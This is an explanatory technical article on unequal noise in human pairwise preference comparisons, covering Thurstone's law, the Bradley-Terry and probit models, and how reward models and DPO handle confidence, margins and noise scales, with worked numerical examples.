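# Unequal noise in human preference comparisons, and how to model it with confidence

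## How comparisons are turned into scores, and where the noise comes in

In a preference comparison, a person sees two options and says which is better. Psychologists have built measuring scales from such answers since the 1920s, economists use them to study choice, and AI developers train language models on them. In each case, a statistical model turns the wins and losses into one score per option. People are not perfectly consistent, so the model has to allow for noise. The two standard models, Bradley-Terry and probit, assume the same amount of noise in every comparison.

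Some comparisons are harder than others, though. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024) gives an example with phone plans. One plan costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte of data, and another costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. Almost anyone can see that the $11 plan is better, since it costs five cents more a month but a dollar less per gigabyte. If the $11 plan is replaced with one that costs $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte, the better choice depends on how much data a person uses, and the break-even point is about 7.4 gigabytes a month. Compared with the $10.95 plan, someone who uses 15 gigabytes a month would save $21.70 with the $32 plan and $14.95 with the $11 plan. For this person, the harder comparison has the larger difference in value, but a model in which mistakes depend only on the size of the difference predicts more mistakes in the easier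 one.

### Random utility

Both standard models rest on an idea called random utility. Each option has a latent utility, the unobserved value a person places on it. At the moment of choice a random error comes on top, and the person picks whichever option has the higher total. With latent utilities $u_A$ and $u_B$ and errors $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$, the person picks A when

$$u_A + \varepsilon_A > u_B + \varepsilon_B, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A < u_A - u_B.$$

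The right-hand side, $u_A - u_B$, is the utility gap. The probability of choosing A is therefore the probability that the difference between two random errors is less than this gap. The remaining step is to choose a distribution for the errors.

Suppose each error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two independent normal errors is also normal, with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, which gives the probit model:

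$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose instead that each error follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with scale $s$. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors of equal scale follows a logistic distribution, and the result is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Lambda\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{s}\right), \qquad \Lambda(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

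Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) present both derivations in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. The choice between them makes little difference because the two curves nearly coincide when their scales are suitably matched, as *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) illustrates.

The noise scale ($\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ or $s$) is the number that divides the utility gap. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance of being chosen. Raising the noise scale to 3 lowers that chance to 58%, but so does keeping the noise scale at 1 and shrinking the gap to one third. Choice probabilities depend only on the ratio of the gap to the noise scale, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

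The usual formula sets the noise scale to 1, so most people who use these models never see it. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists this choice among the assumptions that yield standard Bradley-Terry. Fixing the scale is harmless if the noise is the same everywhere, because utility has no natural unit and one can divide every utility by the common noise scale. *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides from the Transport and Mobility Laboratory on the many-option version of the formula, states the condition as one scale across all options and all people. A model that meets this condition is homoscedastic. In a heteroscedastic model, the noise scale varies between comparisons, so fitting the data with a single scale can distort the scores and even the ranking.

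### Thurstone's five cases

Equal noise was a shortcut from the start. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began from the observation that the same specimen of handwriting strikes the same judge as better on some occasions than on others. He called the standard deviation of these impressions the specimen's "discriminal dispersion". An ambiguous specimen has a large one. His law reads

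$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale (their latent utilities), $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their dispersions, and $r$ is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgment. The term $x_{12}$ is the observed share of judgments favoring specimen 1, converted into standard deviations of a normal curve. Dividing both sides by the square root turns the law into a probit model whose noise scale differs from pair to pair.

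Solving it was another matter. If every pair has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than equations. Thurstone therefore described five cases:

- Case I keeps the full equation for one observer who judges each pair many times. With a single correlation for the whole series, it takes at least five specimens to solve.
- Case II carries the equation over to a group in which each person judges each pair once.
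- Case III sets the correlation to zero.
- Case IV adds that the dispersions differ only moderately, which makes the equation linear and much easier to compute by hand.
- Case V makes all the dispersions equal.

Under Case V the law simplifies to $S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12}$, where 1.4142 is the $\sqrt{2}$ in the probit formula above. The standard probit model is Case V. Thurstone thought Case V good enough for "rather coarse scaling" and wrote that its assumption "should not be made without experimental test".

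Thurstone shows what can go wrong in a companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*. He imagines three handwriting specimens of increasing ambiguity, where B's dispersion is 1.5 times A's and C's is 1.5 times B's. B sits above A by one of A's dispersions, and C sits above B by one of B's, so the gap between C and B is 1.5 times the gap between B and A. Yet judges prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time. Anyone who applied Case V to those percentages would wrongly conclude that the three specimens were evenly spaced.

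Thurstone later ran the experimental test he had asked for. In *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, he had 250 Chicago high-school pupils underline the nationality they would rather associate with in each of 78 pairs drawn from 13 nationalities. The fitted shares missed the observed ones by an average of 3.55 percentage points with equal dispersions and 2.49 with a separate dispersion for each nationality. Some of that improvement is to be expected, because he measured fit on the same data he used to estimate the dozen extra parameters. He took the largest dispersion as a sign that the pupils' attitudes toward that group varied more than their attitudes toward the others. On that reading, the dispersion reflects disagreement between pupils, each of whom may have been quite sure of the answer.

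The same ambiguity about the source of the noise appears in modern work. In Thurstone's Case I, the error is a fluctuation within one judge. In Sun and colleagues' account of AI training data, each annotator answers deterministically from a personal, biased view of the two options, and the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. Both accounts lead to the same formulas.

### Three systems that learn from comparisons

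A reward model is a model trained on preference comparisons to score responses. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe. Developers take a language model and attach a small layer that outputs a single number. They then train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that an annotator chose and one that the annotator rejected, by minimizing

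$$-\log \Lambda\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\big).$$

The score $r$, called the reward, is the latent utility, and the noise scale is 1. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce responses with high rewards.

In reward modeling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot ranking in which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. Without repeated judgments of the same pair of responses, any estimate of how noisy that pair is has to come from its text or from some additional measurement.

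Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its reward for a response is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model in training to its probability under a fixed reference model. The loss is otherwise the same. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model, divided by the noise scale of the comparisons. Developers usually think of $\beta$ as the penalty strength alone, so when they pick one $\beta$ for a whole dataset, they also pick one noise scale for it, perhaps without meaning to.

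Gaussian-process preference learning is used for searches where comparisons are hard to obtain. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, give the example of tuning a car's suspension, where nobody can write down a formula for ride comfort but a person can say which of two settings feels better. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, here over possible utility functions. It typically starts from the assumption that similar settings have similar utility. Each answer updates the distribution through the probit formula, giving a best estimate and a range for the utility of every setting. The search uses both to decide which pair to show next. The standard version again has one $\sigma$ for all comparisons (*DT-PBO*, 2025). This $\sigma$ describes how erratic each answer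 is, so it does not shrink as answers accumulate, unlike the range around an estimate.

### What the noise belongs to

Once the noise scale may vary, a modeler has to decide what it varies with. Thurstone attached it to the option. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, do the same in a reward model that outputs two numbers for each response, a mean reward $r$ and a spread $s$:

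$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right).$$

A response with a large spread makes every comparison it enters noisier. This does not fit the phone plans very well. The $10.95 plan appears in both the easy pair and the hard one, so the extra noise in the hard pair would have to come from the $32 plan. But the choice between the $32 plan and one at $32.05 a month and $2.60 per gigabyte is also trivial.

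The difficulty there belongs to the pair. In a pair-level model the divisor is a distance $d$ between the two options:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = F\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{d(A,B)}\right),$$

with $F$ standing for the normal or logistic curve, or another of the same general shape. He and Natenzon (2024), in *Moderate Utility*, worked out which patterns of choice this class of models permits. Shubatt and Yang build $d$ out of trade-offs, so that for a given utility gap a pair is easier when the options are alike, and easiest when one is better in every respect. They tested the measure on choices between goods with several attributes, lotteries, and delayed payments. On the problems with the most severe trade-offs, participants were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves when the same problem came round again than on those with the mildest. The measure also predicted how unsure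 people said they were and how long they took. Near-ties produce all of these symptoms as well, and Shubatt and Yang report that near-ties cannot fully account for the pattern, which leaves room for them to account for some of it.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) argues that people are most confident when two options are a moderate distance apart, because very close options are hard to tell apart and very distant ones lack a common basis for comparison. The pair-level formula can represent both effects. Close options tend to have a smaller utility gap in the numerator, and distant options have a larger noise scale in the denominator.

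For language models the noise may instead come from the prompt. A vague request leaves it unclear what a good answer would be, and then every pair of answers to it is hard to judge. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, write this as

$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid x) = \Lambda\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{q(x)}\right),$$

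where $q(x)$ is the noise scale of prompt $x$. They warn that the scale they fit in practice may also soak up errors of their own auxiliary models, so it need not equal the noise in people's answers.

Finally, some annotators are steadier than others. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, consider couriers who judge which delivery routes are harder, and give each courier $a$ a precision $\gamma_a$, the inverse of a noise scale:

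$$P(a \text{ ranks } A \text{ over } B) = F\big(\gamma_a (u_A - u_B)\big).$$

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the logistic version for AI systems that act as judges. Other models give each rater a fixed rate of bad answers. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), for instance, a rater follows the Bradley-Terry model only with a certain probability. The two approaches make different predictions about obvious pairs. A rater with low precision still gets those right, while one who answers some questions without looking gets some of them wrong no matter how large the gap is.

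A confidence-based model sets the noise separately for each comparison. It gives comparison $i$ the probability $F(\Delta_i / s(c_i))$, where $\Delta_i$ is the utility gap, $c_i$ is some measure of confidence, and the noise scale $s$ falls as $c_i$ rises. This lets the model account for an annotator who was tired that afternoon or happened to know the subject, but only as well as $c_i$ captures such differences.

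### Four stand-ins for reliability

Nobody observes a noise scale directly, so researchers fall back on one of four measures.

Decision confidence is how sure a person is that a particular choice was right. In a random utility model, the chance of being right depends on the gap in value between the options divided by the noise scale, so a perfectly self-aware person would report more confidence for larger gaps even if the noise never changed. Value certainty is different: it is how sure a person is of the value they give to a single option. A diner may know exactly how much they value each of two dishes and still have little confidence in choosing between them, because they value both equally.

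Preference strength is a graded answer such as "slightly better" or "much better". It appears to measure the utility gap, but it also depends on how each annotator uses the words, since one annotator's "much" is another's "slightly". Khorasani and colleagues treat each grade as information about the gap and convert it into a margin, the amount by which the gap must exceed zero before the comparison counts as satisfied in the loss. They model the noise as depending on the prompt.

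Response time is how long a person takes to answer. People tend to be slow when the options are close in value, which the drift-diffusion model explains as evidence building up gradually toward a threshold. They are also slow when the texts are long or a phone call interrupts them.

When several annotators compare the same pair, agreement is the share who choose the same option. Some developers use this share directly as a soft label, a training target between 0 and 1 that replaces a plain win or loss. Fang and colleagues point out that a Bradley-Terry reward model can match a soft label of 0.6 only by shrinking the gap between the two rewards, whatever the reason for the split. The split may come from a near-tie, and *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) notes that the Bradley-Terry model itself makes both outcomes about equally likely in that case.

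Another is taste. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, observes that a 60% share may mean that everyone picks A six times in ten, or that 60% of people always pick A and the rest never do. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyzes, people chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. On a single utility scale with equal noise, that last figure ought to exceed 84%, so it is tempting to conclude that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But Si constructs a population in which nobody ever hesitates:

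| Share of people | Fixed order of preference |
|---|---|
| 58% | KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks |
| 23% | fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's |
| 16% | fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat |
| 3% | KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's |

Adding up the rows gives all three percentages. In the full snack data, and in a second experiment on judgments of image similarity, Si found that differences between people explained such violations better than difficulty of comparison did.

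## Mathematical analysis: what a fixed noise scale gets wrong

Suppose people compare two responses, X and Y, with the same reference response R. X is better than R by 1 unit of utility, and the difference is easy to see, so the noise scale is 0.5. Y is better than R by 1.5 units, but only a careful reader will notice the difference, so the noise scale is 2. Under the Bradley-Terry model with these noise scales, people choose X over R with probability $\Lambda(1/0.5)$, or 88%, and Y over R with probability $\Lambda(1.5/2)$, or 68%.

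An analyst who fits the usual model, with a noise scale of 1 everywhere, looks for the gaps that would produce these percentages. For an option that wins a share $q$ of its comparisons, that gap is the log-odds

$$\ell = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

X is preferred to R in 88% of comparisons, so the model scores it 2 units above R. Y is preferred to R in 68%, so the model scores it 0.75 units above R. The model therefore ranks X first, although Y is actually better by half a unit. More comparisons would not correct the ranking, because the percentages in this example are already exact.

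Each score equals the true gap divided by the noise scale, so more noise moves an option's score closer to that of the option it was compared with. A response 1.5 units worse than R, also with a noise scale of 2, would score −0.75 and look better than it is. A fixed-noise model therefore underrates good responses that are hard to judge and overrates bad ones. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that this matters for AI training because a response can be fluent but subtly misleading. Xing interprets the inverse of the noise scale as the attention a person gives to a pair.

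One might hope to fix the ranking by comparing X and Y directly. Noise moves a choice toward a coin toss but never past it, so Y would win more than half the time. An example from Xing shows that this may not be enough. Options A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and people compare all three pairs equally often:

| Pair | Utility gap | Noise scale | Better option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 2.5 | 60% |
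| A and C | 2 | 5 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair, but the Bradley-Terry fit wrongly ranks B above A, with scores of 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. When every pair is compared equally often, the model ranks options by their total wins. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 and B about 128, because B loses to A only narrowly and beats C more often than A does.

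A single set of scores can reproduce such data only if the log-odds of A over B plus those of B over C equal those of A over C. Here the first two are 0.4 and 2, but the third is 0.4 rather than 2.4. Xing tested this condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds violated this condition, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance alone (p = 0.008). The best single set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per vote, and part of that was sampling noise. The excess also weakened when Xing counted ties as half wins.

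The misfit in those votes is real but small, and it may come from pooling different voters and prompts. But a good fit is only limited reassurance, because the fixed-noise model can fit the data perfectly and still get the ranking wrong. This happens in the example with X, Y and R, where nobody compares X with Y, so there is no sum to check.

### When the order survives

In theory, a noise scale shared by all comparisons does no harm even if its value is wrong. Experiments in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) support this for a method that always assumes Bradley-Terry noise at one fixed level. On three two-dimensional test problems with various true noise levels and distributions, the method's estimates remained fairly good, though they were generally better when the true noise was low.

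Unequal noise can also leave the order unchanged. When two options both beat a common reference, the model ranks them correctly as long as their noise scales differ by a smaller factor than their gaps from the reference. Y's gap is 1.5 times X's, so if Y's noise scale had been less than 1.5 times X's, or below 0.75, the model would have ranked Y first and only the spacing would have been wrong.

The noise may also vary for reasons unrelated to the options, such as annotators getting tired at random times. Suppose half of all comparisons have a noise scale of 0.5 and half have a noise scale of 2, whatever the options are. An option 1 unit better than R is then chosen over R 75% of the time, and an option 3 units better is chosen 91% of the time. The log-odds are 1.11 and 2.28, so the second gap looks about twice as large as the first, though it is three times as large. The order is still right.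 It is also right when annotators compare all pairs equally often, because the better of two options then wins more often against every opponent.

How much distorted spacing matters depends on what the scores are used for. Sun and colleagues point out that a reward model need only preserve the order of responses if it is used to pick the best of several candidates. In the usual reinforcement learning step, the size of the reward gaps also matters, because training balances reward against a penalty for drifting from the reference model. At the optimum, the log-ratio of two responses' probabilities differs from its reference value by the reward gap divided by the penalty strength. If noise has halved the reward gap, the log-ratio shifts only half as far toward the better response.

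### The result from econometrics

Econometricians have studied the same problem in models of yes-or-no choices. The standard reference is Yatchew and Griliches (1985), *Specification Error in Probit Models*. According to *Removing Specification Errors from the Usual Formulation of Binary Choice Models* (2016), they showed that maximum-likelihood estimates that assume equal noise are inconsistent when the noise is unequal, meaning that they approach the wrong values as the data grow. They also showed that the usual formula for the estimates' uncertainty is then wrong. *Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R* gives the same warning for logit, which uses the same logistic curve as Bradley-Terry.

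This is worse than in ordinary linear regression, where unequal noise makes the standard errors wrong but leaves the estimates centered on the truth, because errors in a measured quantity average out. A choice shows only whether the noisy utility gap was positive or negative, so more noise changes the average answer. A model with a fixed scale can account for that only by changing the utilities.

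Analysts sometimes use "robust" standard errors, but these do not fix the problem. In a simulation on the blog of Stata, a statistical software company, probit estimates of how strongly a variable affects choices were far from the true value. A statistical test rejected the true value in every run, with or without robust standard errors. A more direct remedy is to let the noise depend on a measured variable. *Estimating Heteroskedastic and Instrumental Variable Models for Binary Outcome Variables in R* describes a widely used model of this kind, which political scientists have applied to opinions about abortion policy. It becomes a confidence-based model when the measured variable is confidence.

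Ginker and Lieberman (2016) report a more favorable result in *Robustness of Binary Choice Models to Conditional Heteroscedasticity*. They had in mind data such as stock returns, whose volatility changes over time. They argue that if the noise is independent of the explanatory variables, ignoring changes in its scale multiplies all the coefficients by the same positive factor, so the predicted choices stay the same. In their simulation, with true coefficients of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, probit estimates from 5,000 observations averaged 0.215, 0.576 and 0.649, each about 72% of the true value.

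Ginker and Lieberman's theorem allows almost any distribution of explanatory variables, but the example with random noise scales of 0.5 and 2 shows that it doesn't hold that generally. The noise in that example is unrelated to the options, yet the model multiplies a gap of 1 by 1.11 and a gap of 3 by only 0.76. Their simulation did not expose the problem because it used normally distributed variables, for which the factor is the same for every gap. Their more modest conclusion about direction does carry over to separately scored options, since the model still predicts the right winner against R.

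In preference data, the harm from assuming a fixed noise scale depends on whether the noise is related to what is being compared. If long answers are harder to judge, a fixed-noise reward model will pull their scores toward the scores of the answers they are compared with, and may score good long answers too low because they are hard to judge.

### Four ways to put confidence into the loss

A developer with a confidence measure for each comparison can use it to divide the gap by a noise scale, weight the loss, subtract a margin, or soften the label. The table below gives the loss for a single comparison, where $\Delta$ is the model's current gap in favor of the option the person chose. The pull is the negative gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta$, which measures how strongly the comparison pushes $\Delta$ upward. The last column gives the gap at which training settles if people judge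 the same pair many times and one option wins a share $q$ of the judgments, where $\ell$ is the log-odds of $q$.

| Use of confidence | Loss | Pull | Resting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $-\log\Lambda(\Delta)$ | $\Lambda(-\Delta)$ | $\ell$ |
| Divide by noise scale $s$ | $-\log\Lambda(\Delta/s)$ | $\Lambda(-\Delta/s)/s$ | $s\,\ell$ |
| Weight by $w$ | $-w\log\Lambda(\Delta)$ | $w\,\Lambda(-\Delta)$ | $\ell$ |
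| Subtract margin $m$ | $-\log\Lambda(\Delta-m)$ | $\Lambda(m-\Delta)$ | between $\ell$ and $\ell+m$, if $q$ is above one half |
| Soften the label to $t$ | $-t\log\Lambda(\Delta)-(1-t)\log\Lambda(-\Delta)$ | $t-\Lambda(\Delta)$ | log-odds of $qt+(1-q)(1-t)$ |

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the resting gap for DPO in the first row and notes that it shifts whenever noise changes the label probabilities. The other rows follow in the same way, by finding the gap where the pulls from the two possible answers cancel.

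Applied to X and Y, the four methods give very different results. Suppose that people are confident about X and unsure about Y, and that the developer chooses settings to match:

| Method | Setting for X | Setting for Y | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gap over R | | | 1 | 1.5 |
| No use of confidence | | | 2 | 0.75 |
| Divide | $s=0.5$ | $s=2$ | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weight | $w=2$ | $w=0.5$ | 2 | 0.75 |
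| Margin | $m=1$ | $m=0$ | 2.88 | 0.75 |
| Soft label | $t=1$ | $t=0.9$ | 2 | 0.59 |

Only dividing by the noise scale recovers the true gaps, and it does so because the example supplies the correct scales. Margins and soft labels make the error worse. A margin widens the gap on the confident pair and a softened label narrows the gap on the unsure one, so both treat low confidence as a sign of a small preference. For a given share of wins, dividing instead gives the unsure pair a larger gap, on the assumption that noise has hidden part of the preference. Choosing a method therefore means deciding whether low confidence reflects a small preference or a noisy comparison.

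Weighting does not change either score. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, use weights of 1, 2 and 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better", and note that a higher weight is like sampling the pair more often. Counting every vote on Y three times leaves the share at 68%, so the resting gap stays the same.

The minimum of the weighted loss moves if the weights differ between the two possible answers. If the 68% who choose Y all say "much better" and the 32% who choose R all say "slightly better", the minimum is at 1.85 instead of 0.75. This shift corrects for strength of feeling and is unrelated to the noise scale.

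Reward-model data usually contain one label per pair. For such a pair alone, no finite gap minimizes the plain loss, because a wider gap always lowers it slightly. But the pair shares the model's parameters with thousands of others, so training reaches a compromise among them, and weighting the pairs changes that compromise. In the example with A, B and C, weighting each pair by the inverse of its noise scale still leaves B ahead of A, at 1.78 to 1.69. Weighting by the inverse square puts A ahead, but only by about 0.1, when the true gap is 1. The stronger weights help only by reducing the influence of the noisy pairs, whose gaps the model still gets wrong. Dividing each pair's gap by its correct noise scale recovers the true scores of 2, 1 and 0 exactly.

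A developer can also combine a margin with a noise scale, and then the order of operations matters. Khorasani and colleagues compare the two possibilities:

$$\frac{\Delta-m}{s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\Delta}{s}-m.$$

With a margin of 1 and a noise scale of 2, the first expression becomes positive once the gap exceeds 1, and the second once it exceeds 2. The first suits a margin measured in units of utility, while the second suits one measured in units of noise. In the first expression, a larger noise scale does not change the threshold, but it reduces the magnitude of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap, which is $1/(2s)$ at the threshold.

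### Why dividing differs from down-weighting

A larger noise scale can make a comparison count for less or for more, depending on the gap. Raising the noise scale from 1 to 2 weakens the pull when the gap is below about 1.76 and strengthens it when the gap is above that. At a gap of 0, the pull falls from 0.5 to 0.25, while at a gap of 4 it more than triples, from 0.018 to 0.060.

Dividing the score gap by the noise scale makes the model respond less to surprising answers from noisy comparisons and more to answers it already expected. With a noise scale of 1, a gap of 4 implies that the better option wins 98% of the time, so another win adds almost nothing. With a noise scale of 2, the same gap implies only 88%, so another win is still a reason to widen it. If a person instead chooses the option that the model scored 4 lower, the pull toward that person's answer is 0.98 with a noise scale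 of 1 and 0.44 with a noise scale of 2.

A weak initial pull can cause problems because training stops after a finite number of steps. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* shows this for $\beta$, which acts as the inverse of a noise scale in the DPO loss. In theory, a smaller $\beta$ should let the language model move further from its reference. In runs on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of graded comparisons, the first gradients shrank in proportion to $\beta$, and the model hardly moved at the smallest values. The KL divergence from the reference, per token, was 0.83 at $\beta = 0.002$ and 0.54 at $\beta = 0.01$. These runs used plain gradient descent. The adaptive optimizers that developers normally use hide part of the effect.

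The paper's remedy amounts to dividing the loss by $\beta$, or multiplying it by the noise scale. This keeps the resting gap and restores the initial pull. It works well when one noise scale covers the whole dataset. If a developer instead multiplied each comparison's loss by its own noise scale, every comparison would start with a pull of 0.5. At any positive gap, the noisy comparisons would then pull harder than the clean ones and have more influence than their information justifies.

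### How much one comparison can tell

Fisher information puts a number on that. It measures how sharply the probability of an answer responds to the quantity one wants to estimate, relative to the randomness of the answer. For a comparison with choice probability $p$, the probability changes with the utility gap at a rate of $p(1-p)/s$, and the randomness (the variance of the answer) is $p(1-p)$. The information about the gap is the squared rate divided by the variance:

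$$I = \frac{\big[p(1-p)/s\big]^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{p(1-p)}{s^2}.$$

The variance of an estimate based on $n$ comparisons is roughly $1/(nI)$, where $I$ is the information from one comparison. A comparison with R gives 0.42 units of information for X and 0.054 for Y. To estimate each gap with a standard error of 0.25, an analyst who knew the noise scales would need about 38 comparisons for X and 294 for Y.

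With a fixed noise scale, $p(1-p)$ is largest when both answers are equally likely, so many methods for choosing the next question look for evenly matched pairs. Xing points out that this can backfire when the noise varies. If someone cannot tell two options apart and answers at random, the answers are maximally unpredictable but contain no information about utility. A method that looks for 50–50 pairs may use up its questions on pairs like these.

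Xing also derives a minimum for the easier task of finding out which of two options is better. To keep the chance of a wrong answer at or below $\alpha$, one needs at least

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2 s^2}{\Delta^2}$$

comparisons, where $\Delta$ is now the true gap. Doubling the noise scale quadruples this minimum, and so does halving the gap. For finding the winner, a near-tie and a noisy comparison are equally expensive. For estimating the size of the gap they are very different, because a near-tie under low noise is among the most informative comparisons available.

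### Counting a small gap twice

This analysis assumes the developer knows the noise scales. In practice, the developer would estimate them from a confidence measure, but confidence also falls when the utility gap is small. With a constant noise scale of 1, a gap of 0.5 produces 62% correct choices and a gap of 2 produces 88%, so a self-aware person reports less confidence for the smaller gap.

A developer who reads that lower confidence as extra noise might assign a noise scale of 2 to the first pair and 0.5 to the second. The fitted gaps are then 2 × 0.5 = 1 and 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the fourfold difference in preference has disappeared. The small gap already accounted for the lower accuracy, and the noise scale accounts for it again. In the extreme case, where confidence $c$ is exactly the probability of being right and the developer sets the noise scale to $1/\log\frac{c}{1-c}$, every fitted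 gap equals 1 and the model learns the direction of each preference but not its size.

The model also computes the wrong amount of information for each comparison. Under the true, constant noise, the near-tie carries 0.235 units of information and the clear pair 0.105. With the mistaken noise scales, the model gives 0.059 and 0.42. The clear pair therefore has about seven times the near-tie's influence, when the near-tie should have more than twice the clear pair's.

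Average accuracy over a whole dataset has the same ambiguity. Sun and colleagues analyze a case in which the utilities of responses to a prompt are normally distributed. When the standard deviation of those utilities equals the noise scale, annotators choose correctly 67.5% of the time. Either halving the noise scale or doubling the standard deviation raises accuracy to 77.8%.

Xing calls the two kinds of difficult comparison "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Dividing by a larger noise scale is right only for the second kind, and choice shares alone do not distinguish the two kinds. Confidence can help only to the extent that it varies among comparisons with the same utility gap. Preference strength has the same limitation. Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge that the strength grades in HelpSteer3 cannot distinguish a larger utility gap from one that is only larger relative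 to the noise.

Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, simulated 5,000 datasets with two groups of survey respondents, one with consistent preferences and one that chose at random, meaning a gap of zero. They conclude that an analyst who lets the noise scale differ between the groups can wrongly find that both have the same preferences and that the second group is just noisier. They describe the same problem in a real survey of 318 people about ways to offset damage to marine wildlife, 68 of whom appeared to have answered at random.

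## Mathematical analysis: telling a small gap from a large noise

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B. In the Bradley-Terry model, the utility gap is then about 0.4 times the noise scale. The gap could be 0.2 with a noise scale of 0.5, or 4 with a noise scale of 10. If the gap is 0.2, the responses are nearly equal and it hardly matters which one a language model learns to give. If the gap is 4, A is much better but many people miss the reason, perhaps because B contains a mistake deep in a long calculation.

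Asking more people the same question pins down the ratio of gap to noise and nothing else. Xing shows this by computing the Fisher information for both unknowns at once. With $\Delta$ for the gap, $\beta$ for the inverse of the noise scale and $p$ for the choice probability, it is

$$p(1-p)\begin{pmatrix} \beta^2 & \beta\Delta \\ \beta\Delta & \Delta^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant of this matrix is zero, because $\beta^2\Delta^2 - (\beta\Delta)^2 = 0$. In other words, one can change the gap and the noise scale together without changing the probability of any answer.

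A network of comparisons can't separate gaps from noise if every pair may have its own noise scale, even though the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Xing proves that any set of scores then fits the data, provided that the majority in each pair favors the option with the higher score. Each pair's noise scale just has to equal its gap divided by the observed log-odds. In the earlier example with A, B and C, utilities of 100, 1 and 0 fit as well as the true 2, 1 and 0, with noise scales of about 248 for A and B, 250 for A and C, and 0.5 for B and C. If people also have habits that may differ from pair to pair, such as favoring the response on the left, any scores will fit, whichever option the majority favors.

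### What the Gaussian reward model leaves open

A model therefore has to restrict the noise somehow. Fang and colleagues, whose Gaussian reward model ties it to each response's spread $s$, prove that two changes to the means $r$ and the spreads leave every choice probability the same. One is adding a constant $b$ to all the means, which cancels when one mean is subtracted from another. The other is multiplying all the means and all the spreads by a positive number $c$:

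$$\frac{c\,r_A - c\,r_B}{\sqrt{c^2 s_A^2 + c^2 s_B^2}} = \frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}.$$

If $b$ and $c$ had to be the same for every prompt, this freedom would be as harmless as the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so $b$ and $c$ can differ from prompt to prompt. A prompt whose answers differ greatly in quality but are hard to judge then looks the same as one whose answers are nearly alike and easy to judge. Khorasani and colleagues note the same freedom in their model, where each prompt has its own noise scale. Most prompts also have only one pair of responses, which leaves a single choice share for estimating two means and two spreads.

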